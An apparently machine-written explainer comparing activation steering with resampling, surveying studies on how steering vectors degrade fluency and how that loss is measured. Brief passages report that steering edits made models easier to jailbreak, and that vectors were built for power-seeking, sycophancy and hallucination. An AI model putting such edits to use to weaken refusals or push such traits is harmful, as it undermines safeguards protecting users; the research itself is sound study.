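# Why editing a language model's activations damages fluency while resampling its outputs preserves it

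## What do editing activations and resampling outputs change?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. People often want a model to favour some behaviour, such as being more polite or making fewer false statements, without training it again. They can do this by editing activations or by resampling outputs. An activation edit changes numbers that the model computes on the way to its probabilities. Resampling draws several outputs from the unmodified model and keeps one that shows the behaviour. Strong activation edits tend to make text repetitive or incoherent, while resampling usually gives text about as fluent as the model's ordinary output.

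In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) give three example answers to a prompt that asks for a short restaurant review. The positive one is "The food was excellent and the service was wonderful", and the negative one calls the food terrible. The broken one, "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##", contains a word of praise but isn't a review. The researchers therefore score preference, meaning whether the answer is positive or negative, separately from utility, meaning whether it is a readable answer to the prompt. Suppose someone wants a positive answer that is still a review.

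### How a transformer arrives at a probability

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the standard design as a stack of layers, from 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. Suppose a model has written "The food was" and is about to generate the next token. It looks up "was" in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer, several thousand in current models), and adds information about the token's position. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, and the running total is called the token's residual stream. The token's activation at a given layer is the value of the vector there.

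Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes a weighted sum of information from the current token and the earlier ones, with more weight on the more relevant tokens; at "was", a good deal of the weight might fall on "food". The feedforward part is a small network that processes each token separately, so attention is the only route by which one token's activations affect another's. Both parts add their results to the stream and overwrite nothing:

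$$h \leftarrow h + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{Feedforward}(\text{norm}(h))$$

(The attention part also uses the normalised activations of earlier tokens, which the formula leaves out.) The view of a transformer as a stream that layers add to comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They point out that the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

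The "norm" in the formula is layer normalisation. Before each part, the model copies the activation, subtracts the mean of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a scale and an offset learned in training. Doubling every number in the activation would leave the normalised copy the same, so a layer's input depends on the proportions among the numbers and hardly at all on their overall size. The model normalises only the copy, so the stream keeps its size.

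After the last layer comes one more normalisation, and then the model multiplies the result by a matrix that yields one score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and it grows exponentially with that difference. If "excellent" and "terrible" both have a logit of 5 and "19" has a logit of −1, then "19" is about 400 times less likely than either word, because $e^6 \approx 403$. Every token has a nonzero probability, so an unedited model could in principle write the broken review, but it would need a long run of such unlikely draws.

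The model then draws a token from these probabilities, appends it, and repeats the whole computation for the next position. The probability of a complete review $y$ for a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The base distribution is the set of these probabilities, over all possible outputs, for the unmodified model.

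### Editing the activations

The most common activation edit adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model runs. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) described an early method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", took the difference between the two sets of activations at one layer, multiplied it by a coefficient, and added the result while the model processed another prompt. With this edit, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

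A single pair of prompts is a noisy source, since "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each of their pairs was one multiple-choice question with two different endings: the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the letter of the answer that shows its opposite. They recorded the activation $a_L$ at layer $L$, at the position of the letter, and took the mean difference:

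$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\, c^+,\, c^-) \in D} \left[ a_L(p, c^+) - a_L(p, c^-) \right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of questions $p$ with their two endings $c^+$ and $c^-$. Subtraction cancels what the two members of a pair share, and averaging over the pairs tends to remove random differences between them. For the restaurant review, $D$ could hold a few hundred questions that each offer a favourable and an unfavourable opinion of a place. The favourable opinion should be option "A" about half the time, or the vector would partly encode the letter.

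With the vector in hand, the edit is a single addition at the chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Panickssery and colleagues applied it at every token after the user's prompt. To choose the layer, they tried all of them with multipliers $\alpha$ of −1 and 1, where a negative multiplier pushes towards the opposite behaviour. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the effect was largest around layer 13. In one example, a user suggests eating only dessert at every meal, and the model gave readable answers with a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) at multipliers of both 2 and −2. At 2 it called the diet a great idea, and at −2 it declined to recommend it and explained why.

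The multiplier alone is a poor guide to how big an edit is, because steering vectors differ in length and so do the activations they land on. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses a ratio that allows comparison across layers and models:

$$\eta = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{r}$$

where $r$ is the average norm (length) of the unedited activations at that layer. If activations have a norm of 50 and the steering vector a norm of 10, a multiplier of 2 gives an edit strength of 0.4, so the added vector is 40% as long as the typical activation it joins.

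In the "The food was" example, the edit adds the vector partway up the stack, and every later layer takes the altered vector as its input. Part of the effect on the logits is direct. If $w_i$ is the column of the final matrix for token $i$, whatever remains of the added vector at the top changes that token's logit by about $\alpha\, v \cdot w_i$ (ignoring the last normalisation). The rest comes from the later layers, whose outputs change because their input did. The edit changes the logits of the whole vocabulary, including "19" as well as "excellent" and "terrible", and nobody chooses the size of each change.

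### Resampling the outputs

Resampling needs a way to judge finished reviews, such as a classifier that labels each one positive or negative, or a model that scores it. This score is generally called the reward.

Rejection sampling, in its simplest form, goes as follows:

1. Draw a complete review from the unmodified model.
2. Run the test on it.
3. Return the review if it passes; otherwise discard it and go back to step 1.

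If the model writes a positive review half the time, this takes two draws on average, and if it does so once in a hundred times it takes a hundred. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the general procedure, which dates from 1951. The aim is to sample from a target distribution $q$ using draws from another distribution $p$. The method requires that the density ratio $q(y)/p(y)$, the probability of an output under the target divided by its probability under $p$, never exceeds some number $M$. Each draw $y$ is then accepted with probability

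$$\frac{q(y)}{M\,p(y)}$$

The pass-or-fail version is a special case. Suppose the target is the base distribution restricted to positive reviews, and let $s$ be the share of the model's reviews that are positive. The density ratio is then $1/s$ for positive reviews and 0 for all others. Setting $M = 1/s$ makes the acceptance probability 1 for positive reviews and 0 for the rest, which gives the three steps above. Any two positive reviews keep the relative odds they had in the unmodified model.

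Best-of-n draws n reviews from the unmodified model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest reward. With n = 4 and rewards of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, it returns the second review. It always stops after n draws, so if all n reviews are negative, it returns a negative one. Rejection sampling returns only reviews that pass, but it may run for a very long time before it finds one.

Xiong and colleagues warn that many papers write "rejection sampling" when they mean best-of-n. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the term for a training method that draws outputs, scores them, selects some, and then trains the model further on the selected outputs. This training changes the model, so results about the method don't automatically apply to selection alone.

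Controlled decoding predicts the reward that the finished text will get and uses that prediction to reweight or choose tokens, or short blocks of tokens, during generation. Like resampling, it leaves the activations unchanged, but it changes the probabilities at each step, whereas resampling evaluates whole outputs.

### Where each method acts

Xu and colleagues point out that adding $\alpha v$ to a layer's output is equivalent to changing the layer's bias, the constant vector that the layer adds whatever its input. An activation edit therefore amounts to a small, temporary change to the model's weights. The edited model has its own probabilities for every token, and no step compares them with the original model's. If the edit makes "19" likely after "service", the model will write it.

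Lambert stresses that best-of-n does not modify the underlying model. Rejection sampling doesn't modify it either. The model generates every candidate review with the same computation as any other output, and with the same probabilities at every token. The reward is applied only once the text is complete. Selection can change how often a given kind of review reaches the user, but it can only return reviews that the unmodified model generated.

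This restriction is one reason people edit activations instead. Turner and colleagues imagine a model trained on the writings of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Prose that is both eloquent and mathematical would be very improbable under such a model, so resampling would almost never produce it, and perhaps no prompt would bring it out. They conjecture that an edit might switch on both abilities at once. Edits also take less compute, since they require one addition per token, while resampling requires n complete outputs.

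### Two measures of change

KL divergence measures how far a changed distribution $q$ departs from the base distribution $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \ln \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is the average logarithm of the density ratio over outputs drawn from $q$, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Take just two outcomes, a positive and a negative review, with base probabilities of 0.5 each, and suppose some method changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. Then

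$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 - 0.16 = 0.37 \text{ nats}$$

Now suppose the two outcomes are a coherent and an incoherent review, with base probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, and the method changes these to 0.8 and 0.2. The divergence is about 0.88 nats, although the method moves only 20 percentage points of probability, compared with 40 before. Making a very rare outcome common adds much more divergence than making a common outcome more common, because the density ratio for the rare outcome is large, in this case 200 for incoherent reviews.

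Perplexity measures how surprising one particular text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\exp\left( -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The choice of scoring model matters because an edited model may well assign high probabilities to its own damaged text. Turner and colleagues used a separate, unedited model to score the fluency of their steered movie reviews.

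### The claim, and why it is one of degree

A fair comparison of editing and resampling requires both to have the same effect. Suppose each raises the share of positive reviews from 50% to 90%. The claim is that the edited model's reviews will usually be less fluent than the resampled ones, and that the gap will widen as the interventions get stronger.

Editing activations does not necessarily ruin text. Panickssery and colleagues saw the quality of open-ended answers fall at large multipliers and used only smaller ones, which barely changed scores on a broad exam-style benchmark. Xu and colleagues found that utility stays near its maximum in a narrow range around a multiplier of zero and declines outside it. Raj set explicit limits on how much an edit could reduce accuracy. On fresh questions, some edits stayed within even the strictest limit and others did not.

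Lambert notes that resampling with more candidates helps only if the reward model scores good answers above bad ones. If the reward for restaurant reviews only counted words of praise, choosing among n = 4 candidates would probably do no harm. But with n = 100,000, the winner would be whichever review had the most words of praise, and it might read rather like the broken one, even though the unmodified model wrote every word.

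## How much fluency do activation edits cost, and how is the loss measured?

Anyone can see that the restaurant review is broken, but a study of activation edits may produce hundreds of thousands of texts, so researchers mostly rely on automatic measures. The common ones are perplexity under another model, the type-token ratio, ratings from a model judge, and accuracy on benchmarks. Each detects some kinds of damage and misses others, so estimates of how much an edit reduces fluency depend a good deal on the measure.

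### Four measures and their faults

Researchers usually measure the loss of fluency by the perplexity of the edited model's text under a separate, unedited model. But predictable text isn't always fluent. After a phrase has appeared three or four times, a language model assigns a high probability to its appearing again, so text that keeps repeating itself gets a low perplexity. Perplexity may also be high for a sentence that is merely inventive.

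The type-token ratio is the number of distinct words in a text divided by the total number of words. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), a model edited towards the concept "carrot" wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. That sentence has ten words, six of them distinct, so the ratio is 0.6 for one copy, 0.3 for two and 0.06 for ten. The ratio also falls as good prose gets longer, because words like "the" recur, so comparisons are only fair between texts of similar length. And it doesn't detect nonsense that rarely repeats words. The broken review ("food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##") has seven items, six of them distinct, which gives a high ratio of 0.86, though its perplexity would probably be high too.

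A model judge is a large language model that reads a text and rates it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, set a pattern that several later studies follow. Their judge gives three separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2: $C$ for how clearly an answer expresses the wanted concept, $I$ for how well it relates to the user's instruction, and $F$ for how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

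$$\text{overall} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

The overall score is zero if any rating is zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while one with ratings of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, even though its ordinary average is 1.33. The overall score is useful for ranking methods, but a low score could mean either a garbled answer or a fluent one that never mentions the concept.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that the edited model still answers correctly. A common benchmark is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The model only has to rank a few given options, so a good score is weak evidence that its long answers are still fluent.

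### Loops with low perplexity

Macocco and colleagues compared the measures that take little compute with a judge. They used four open models, Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters and SmolLM3 with 3 billion. They tested a base version of each, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests. The task was to make the model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, kidneys or golf, in reply to 100 generic prompts like "Tell a story".

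Macocco and colleagues used five methods, three of which were activation edits. The first was the mean-difference vector of Panickssery and colleagues. The second, inference-time intervention, takes its vector from a classifier that separates activations on text about the concept from activations on other text. The third, Linear AcT, rescales and shifts activations so that their distribution on other text matches their distribution on text about the concept. The other two methods were a prompt like "You are an expert of carrots" and light fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept. They generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens for every combination of concept, method and model.

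They then averaged each measure for each model and method, including the unedited models, which gave 48 averages. Perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with judged fluency, while the type-token ratio had one of 0.81. A few of their example texts show why perplexity did not track fluency. A loop of "Carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.3, slightly better than the 5.2 of a plain, correct description of the vegetable. The question "What is the sound of the carrot?" had a perplexity of 50.3, though its only faults are that it is short and odd.

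Perplexity can still be informative despite its correlation of 0. Low values came from both simple, fluent text and loops, while many high values came from fine-tuned models whose prose was fluent but ornate, so the relationship cancelled out across the averages. The type-token ratio did well because so many of the failures were loops, and the sampling settings may have contributed to those. At each step the models drew only from the most likely tokens that together held 60% of the probability, which excludes most stray tokens and probably encourages repetition. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough to detect subtler damage from future edits.

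The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers rated about 1,200 of the texts themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, and gave the same fluency rating as the judge about 85% of the time. Corrected for chance, that agreement is 0.62 (kappa, where 1 is perfect). Agreement among the human raters, averaged over all the ratings on a small shared set, was 0.82. On how well the texts related to the instruction, agreement between the judge and the humans was only 0.46, largely because the judge gave full marks to texts that merely elaborated on the prompt. Small differences in judged fluency therefore mean little, although a judge can still distinguish repetitive loops from normal paragraphs.

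### Adding a concept and removing one

In the base models, edits that succeeded in introducing the concept greatly reduced fluency and relevance to the prompt, and much of the loss came from repetition. Of the three edits, mean-difference vectors gave the best compromise between introducing the concept and preserving fluency and relevance. The same edits had little effect in the instruction-tuned models. Concept ratings were hardly above those of the unedited models, and most texts were indistinguishable from unedited ones, so fluency stayed near its maximum. High fluency is therefore evidence of a good edit only if the edit also changed the text as intended.

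Not all instruction-tuned models show this resistance. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 Chat with mean-difference vectors, and Raj did the same with four instruction-tuned models. Macocco and colleagues advise testing each combination of edit and model, and tuning the settings where the method allows it, so their own edits may have been too weak for the instruction-tuned versions.

Prompting and fine-tuning were better than the edits at introducing a concept, and their text was more fluent. But on inputs designed to provoke toxic replies, all three edits reduced toxicity more than prompting or fine-tuning did, often by a significant margin. The prompting method used simple requests to be polite and harmless, and more carefully developed prompts might have closed the gap. Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that prompting works better than editing.

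### From edit strength to text quality

Text quality usually stays flat while an edit is weak, begins to fall at some strength, and then collapses. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found this pattern in summaries of chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They steered thirteen models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, towards or away from a topic, positive sentiment, toxicity or simple language, with multipliers from −5 to 5. They measured quality by perplexity, the share of distinct word pairs (related to the type-token ratio), and similarity to reference summaries.

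For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, similarity to the reference summaries held steady at sentiment multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5 and then declined. With the toxicity vector it dropped substantially as soon as the multiplier exceeded 1. Beyond 2 in either direction, quality fell substantially in every model. (These multipliers don't carry over to other studies.)

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. First, the model invents facts that fit the steering vector. With a positive sentiment vector, for example, it added happy events missing from the source article. At higher strengths, the text turns into repeated strings of words associated with the vector. Fluency measures detect only the second stage. An edit that is slightly too strong might produce a well-written restaurant review that praises an invented free dessert, and the review would still do well on perplexity,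 type-token ratio and judged fluency. Sentiment vectors led to more invention than vectors for simple language, presumably because a summary can be simplified by changing only its wording, while making it happier requires happier events.

Past a certain strength, a stronger edit can produce less of the intended behaviour as well as worse text. In the summaries, topic scores rose up to a multiplier of 2 but were lower at 5, where the text had broken down. Wu and colleagues found that the concept rating also rose and then fell as edits at earlier layers got stronger, while at later layers it more or less kept rising.

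Some measures have no flat stretch. Wu and colleagues found that the rating for relevance to the instruction fell with every increase in strength, for all the edits they tested. Part of this drop comes from the task, since they asked models to work in concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge even when the instruction had nothing to do with them. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, found that some weak edits improved scores unrelated to the target. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so they came from the particular direction and not from weak disturbance in general.

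Braun and colleagues got more effect before the damage rose sharply by combining edits with prompts that asked for the same property. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a multiplier of 0.5 plus a prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a multiplier of 1.5 alone. At high multipliers, the combination did more damage than the edit alone, but a user can stop at a much lower multiplier. Braun and colleagues also tried skipping the edit at tokens whose activations already lay further towards the target than the average positive example, which reduced both the damage and the effect.

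### Edits against prompts

Prompting is a useful comparison because it changes behaviour without editing activations. Braun and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect on the quality of summaries, though it gave weaker control in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, news summaries from the 1-billion-parameter Llama model averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. The steering vector gave 0.20 at a multiplier of 1 and 0.79 at a multiplier of 2, a level that prompting did not reach.

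Wu and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using 500 concepts and two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept and edit, they tried 14 strengths on half of the test instructions, kept the best, and scored it on the other half. On the overall scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.89. Among the methods they class as steering, ReFT-r1, which trains its vector on example answers, scored highest at 0.54. Mean-difference vectors scored 0.24, and directions from sparse autoencoders (networks trained to break activations down into many separate features) scored 0.17. LoReFT, which they class as fine-tuning although it works by a learned change to activations, scored 0.74.

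The ranking isn't settled. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found that sparse autoencoders come close to fine-tuning on the same benchmark if features are chosen and named using labelled examples. Some of the low scores in the original comparison therefore reflect poorly chosen directions rather than a limit on what adding a vector can do.

Yang and colleagues report separate ratings, which are more useful here because overall scores combine a method's effect with the damage it does. They compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and set each adjustable method to the strength that gave the best overall score. The table shows changes from the unedited 2-billion-parameter model on English prompts, with every rating on a scale from 0 to 2.

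| Method | How it works | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Instruction written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | Light fine-tuning of the weights | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| LoReFT | Learned change within a small subspace of the activations | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| A-PSR | Learned vectors at all layers, with strength varying by token | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
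| ReFT-r1 | Learned vector at one layer | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| SSV | Vector trained to make example answers likely | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| DiffMean | Mean difference between activations | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The mean-difference vector, the most common kind of edit, had a fluency loss almost as large as its concept gain. A-PSR gained about four times as much in concept and lost about a quarter as much fluency. Editing activations therefore doesn't have to damage fluency heavily, though the simplest edits are much worse than the best. A-PSR also had a larger concept gain than the prompt, but its answers strayed further from the question. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven side effects, including those on fluency, knowledge, mathematics and safety, any activation edit with a larger effect than the prompt also had larger side effects.

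The vectors came from English data, and fluency losses grew for nine of the thirteen methods when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The mean-difference vector introduced the concept as well as it had in English, but its fluency loss rose from 0.26 to 0.58. Someone who chose the strength on English prompts would have underestimated the damage in the other languages.

The gap is widest for exact instructions. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived vectors from questions with and without an added instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, to use no commas, or to end with the sentence "Hope this helps!". They applied each vector to new questions without the instruction. An answer counted as a success if it obeyed the constraint, was coherent and addressed the question. Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, the best edit succeeded 28.0%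 to 39.3% of the time, while stating the instruction succeeded 89.9% to 95.6% of the time. No edit produced the fixed closing sentence. Much of the gap probably comes from edits failing to control the model rather than damaging its text, since a single direction seems a poor way to specify an exact string of words.

The same benchmark includes a clearer case of damage, in which Cai and colleagues tried to shorten the reasoning that models write before answering mathematics problems. In Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), a mean-difference vector cut the length by 19% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 30.6%, while a prompt cut the length by 30% and lowered accuracy only to 47.2%. The edits hardly changed the length in the other two models and did little harm.

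Edits did better than the prompt on some tests, mostly by small margins. When Qwen3 had to use software tools over several turns of conversation, it succeeded 10.5% of the time with the best edit and 9.5% with the prompt. On a set of mathematics problems, the best edit raised Qwen3's accuracy from 81.4% to 84.3%, while the prompt lowered it to 79.3%. Cai and colleagues found that such gains didn't reliably carry over to other sets of problems.

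### Choosing edits under a loss budget

Raj asks how strong an edit can be if its user accepts only a fixed loss. The study covers four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, each in two directions, for 56 combinations. For each behaviour, Raj builds mean-difference vectors and picks a layer based only on the size of the behavioural effect. Raj considers capability only when choosing the multiplier $\alpha$, which ranges from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5.

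Three multiple-choice benchmarks act as guards: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation of a passage). For each benchmark $k$, let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy. A multiplier is admissible under a loss budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Raj picks the admissible multiplier with the largest behavioural effect, or zero if no edit is both admissible and useful. Raj then freezes this setting and tests it again on new questions. The setting passes if the lower end of the interval for the behavioural effect is above zero and all three benchmarks still meet the budget.

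At a budget of 1 percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations ended up with no edit. Of the remaining 24 edits, 23 kept their behavioural effect on fresh questions, but only 9 (37.5%) met the accuracy condition, all of which also kept their effect. At 3 points, 48 of 55 edits kept their effect, 44 met the accuracy condition, and 40 (72.7%) did both. At 5 points, 43 of 56 (76.8%) did both. The average behavioural effect was stable, at 12.5 percentage points on the data used for selection and 12.4 on fresh data.

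The low survival rate at 1 point needs careful interpretation because the test is very strict there. Suppose an edit changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse. Its average effect on accuracy is zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.1 points below zero, so the edit fails. Some edits probably passed the first time because of a lucky set of questions and then failed the retest. Raj accepts that conservative bounds, as well as real damage, may explain the low survival rate. This problem matters much less at 3 points, so the survival rate there is better evidence that many moderate edits leave multiple-choice accuracy roughly intact.

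Keeping accuracy on the three guards did not prevent losses elsewhere. For the edits chosen at 3 points, Raj measured perplexity in a different way, by how poorly the edited model predicted ordinary Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose by 6.6% on average, and more for stronger edits. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning, fell by 10.2 points on average. However, that test had only 64 questions, and only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a loss clearly greater than chance.

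Raj also collected open-ended answers in 288 sets of three, with one unedited answer and one edited in each direction. In 12 of the sets, all from Llama 3.1, an edited model was still writing after 4,096 tokens, a problem that multiple-choice questions could not have revealed. The intended effects also did not always carry over to free writing. Edits raised and lowered sycophancy as intended, but edits meant to increase hallucination (making things up) and edits meant to reduce it both increased it slightly.

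Goyal and Daumé (2026) report more favourable results in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They test whether an edit changes only what it should, a property they call specificity. It has three parts: whether the edit preserves general abilities and fluency, whether it preserves closely related behaviour, and whether it still preserves that related behaviour under unusual conditions. Their main example is overrefusal, where a model refuses a harmless request, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, because it sounds dangerous. They tested five kinds of edit on four models of up to 8 billion parameters and tuned the strength to reduce overrefusal while keeping refusals of harmful requests.

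At these strengths, fluency and accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K mostly did not change significantly. The exception was SSV on Qwen 2.5, where MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33% and the perplexity of the answers rose from about 4 to about 16. Goyal and Daumé scored fluency only by perplexity, so their test could have missed loops. But reducing overrefusal is a modest change to a behaviour the model already has, so it plausibly needs only a weak edit.

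The edited models still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they were much easier to jailbreak with prompts designed to get around refusals. On Llama 3.1, the mean-difference edit cut the safety score under jailbreak prompts from 0.55 to 0.27 but hardly changed fluency. Models edited to stop them from making claims that their source doesn't support also had good general scores but poor robustness.

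### No resampling baseline, and mostly small models

These studies compare edits with prompts, fine-tuning and the unedited model, but not with resampling. Prompting is the nearest substitute for resampling, since it shows how fluent a model can be when it displays the behaviour without an edit. It is imperfect because a prompt changes the probability of every output, can fail to produce the behaviour, and needs one output instead of the n that resampling draws. Edited outputs are less fluent than prompted ones, so they are probably also less fluent than resampled ones when the wanted behaviour is common enough to appear in a few draws, but the studies don't show by how much.

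Most of the models are small by current standards, and all are open, since an activation edit requires access to the model's internals. Only Braun and colleagues tested models with more than 14 billion parameters. They found that larger models were easier to control and kept their quality better at edit strengths that ruined small ones. Macocco and colleagues also found that larger models produced more fluent text, but the edits worked less well on them. The two studies used different edits and tasks, and it remains unclear whether a much larger model would lose less fluency for the same effect or would just need a stronger edit.

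## Do edits create activations the model never met in training?

Almost every activation edit produces activations that the model never computed in training, and this claim has strong support. A popular explanation of the lost fluency is that the later layers can't process such activations properly. That explanation is harder to establish, because unfamiliar activations often do no harm, and few studies measure how unfamiliar an activation is separately from how bad the text gets.

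### The activation-manifold hypothesis

An activation of 4,096 numbers could lie anywhere in a 4,096-dimensional space, but ordinary text seems to produce activations in only a small part of it. Xu and colleagues call this part the activation manifold, a manifold being roughly a smooth curve or surface of any number of dimensions. Training adjusts the later layers only for activations on or near the manifold, which they learn to turn into sensible probabilities. Their output for any other activation is a by-product of the weights learned for those.

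A steering vector moves every activation in the same direction, while the manifold presumably curves. A small edit therefore leaves the activation close to the manifold, but a large one moves it away, often giving it an unusually large norm as well as an unusual direction. If so, text quality should stay flat for weak edits and then collapse as they get stronger, as Braun and colleagues saw in their summaries.

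Xu and colleagues turn this into two assumptions. First, for inputs the model handles reliably, the activation at a given layer almost always lies within a small distance of the manifold. Second, each activation has a "validity" between 0 and 1, which measures how well the remaining layers can decode it and never rises with distance from the manifold. They also assume that average validity falls as the multiplier $\alpha$ moves away from zero, and that this fall accounts for most of the lost capability.

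### Preference and utility as log-odds

To test the idea, Xu and colleagues needed separate numbers for the wanted effect and the damage. They took pairs of matched answers to the same prompt, a positive one $A^+$ and a negative one $A^-$. They assumed that the probability of each is the probability of a valid answer multiplied by the probability of that attitude. The two scores are then

$$\text{preference} = \ln \frac{P(A^+)}{P(A^-)}, \qquad \text{utility} = \ln \frac{P(A^+) + P(A^-)}{1 - P(A^+) - P(A^-)}$$

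Suppose the unedited model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a short positive restaurant review and 0.01 to a short negative one. Preference is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ and utility is $\ln(0.03/0.97) \approx -3.5$. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.009 and 0.001, preference rises to 2.2 and utility falls to −4.6.

Utility in this sense is a narrow measure because every answer except the two chosen ones counts as a failure, including thousands of other good reviews. An edit that made the model favour a different well-written positive review would lower utility without damaging anything.

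Xu and colleagues then chose a formula for average validity. For positive multipliers it is

$$D(\alpha) = \left(1 + \frac{(\alpha - \alpha_+)^2}{L_+}\right)^{-p_+}$$

and negative multipliers get their own $\alpha_-$, $L_-$ and $p_-$. Here $\alpha_+$ is the multiplier at which the straight line meets the manifold, $L_+$ sets how far the activation can go before validity drops much, and $p_+$ sets how steeply it drops. With $\alpha_+ = 0$, $L_+ = 4$ and $p_+ = 1$, validity is 0.8 at a multiplier of 1, 0.5 at 2 and 0.1 at 6.

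The edit also pushes preference directly, at a rate $a$, so the two curves are

$$\text{preference}(\alpha) = (a\alpha + c)\,D(\alpha) + b, \qquad \text{utility}(\alpha) = c'\,D(\alpha) + b'$$

The values of $a$, $b$, $c$, $b'$ and $c'$ come from fitting the curves to data. Utility has no term for a direct push because Xu and colleagues assume that a direction such as sentiment has almost no component along the direction for competence. If $a = 1$ and $b = c = 0$, the example values of validity give a preference of 0.8 at a multiplier of 1, 1.0 at 2 and 0.6 at 6. The formula can therefore reproduce another finding from the summaries, that a very strong edit may produce less of the intended behaviour than a moderate one.

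### A close fit and its limits

The curves fit closely. Xu and colleagues used Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), with data on psychopathic personality, power-seeking and ten AxBench concepts. They measured fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation a curve accounts for. Averaged over the datasets, $R^2$ was between 0.94 and 0.99 for preference and 0.98 or 0.99 for utility.

But the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers and the utility curve has eight, or eight and seven if the two halves of each curve must meet at zero. Depending on $p_+$, preference can rise and collapse, level off, or keep rising, so the formula would fit most smooth curves anyone is likely to observe. The formulas also allow preference and utility to have different decay functions, although both should reflect distance from the same manifold. Xu and colleagues infer that distance from the drop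 in scores, so a good fit can't confirm that distance caused the drop.

Predicting new data is a harder test. When curves fitted to the training questions were applied to the test questions, the utility curves for steering vectors had an $R^2$ of at least 0.96 in 17 of 18 cases and 0.37 in the other. Preference curves did less well, and some curves for weight edits failed badly. One had an $R^2$ of −12, and any value below zero is worse than always guessing the average. The AxBench test sets had only eight questions per concept, so noise may explain some of these failures. Overall, the effect of a fixed vector on utility seems regular enough to predict, whatever its cause.

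Small edits in one direction sometimes raised utility slightly. Xu and colleagues suggest that the unedited activation may not lie exactly on the manifold for utility. That's possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because fewer results would count against it if ordinary activations can lie off the manifold and utility may peak on either side of zero.

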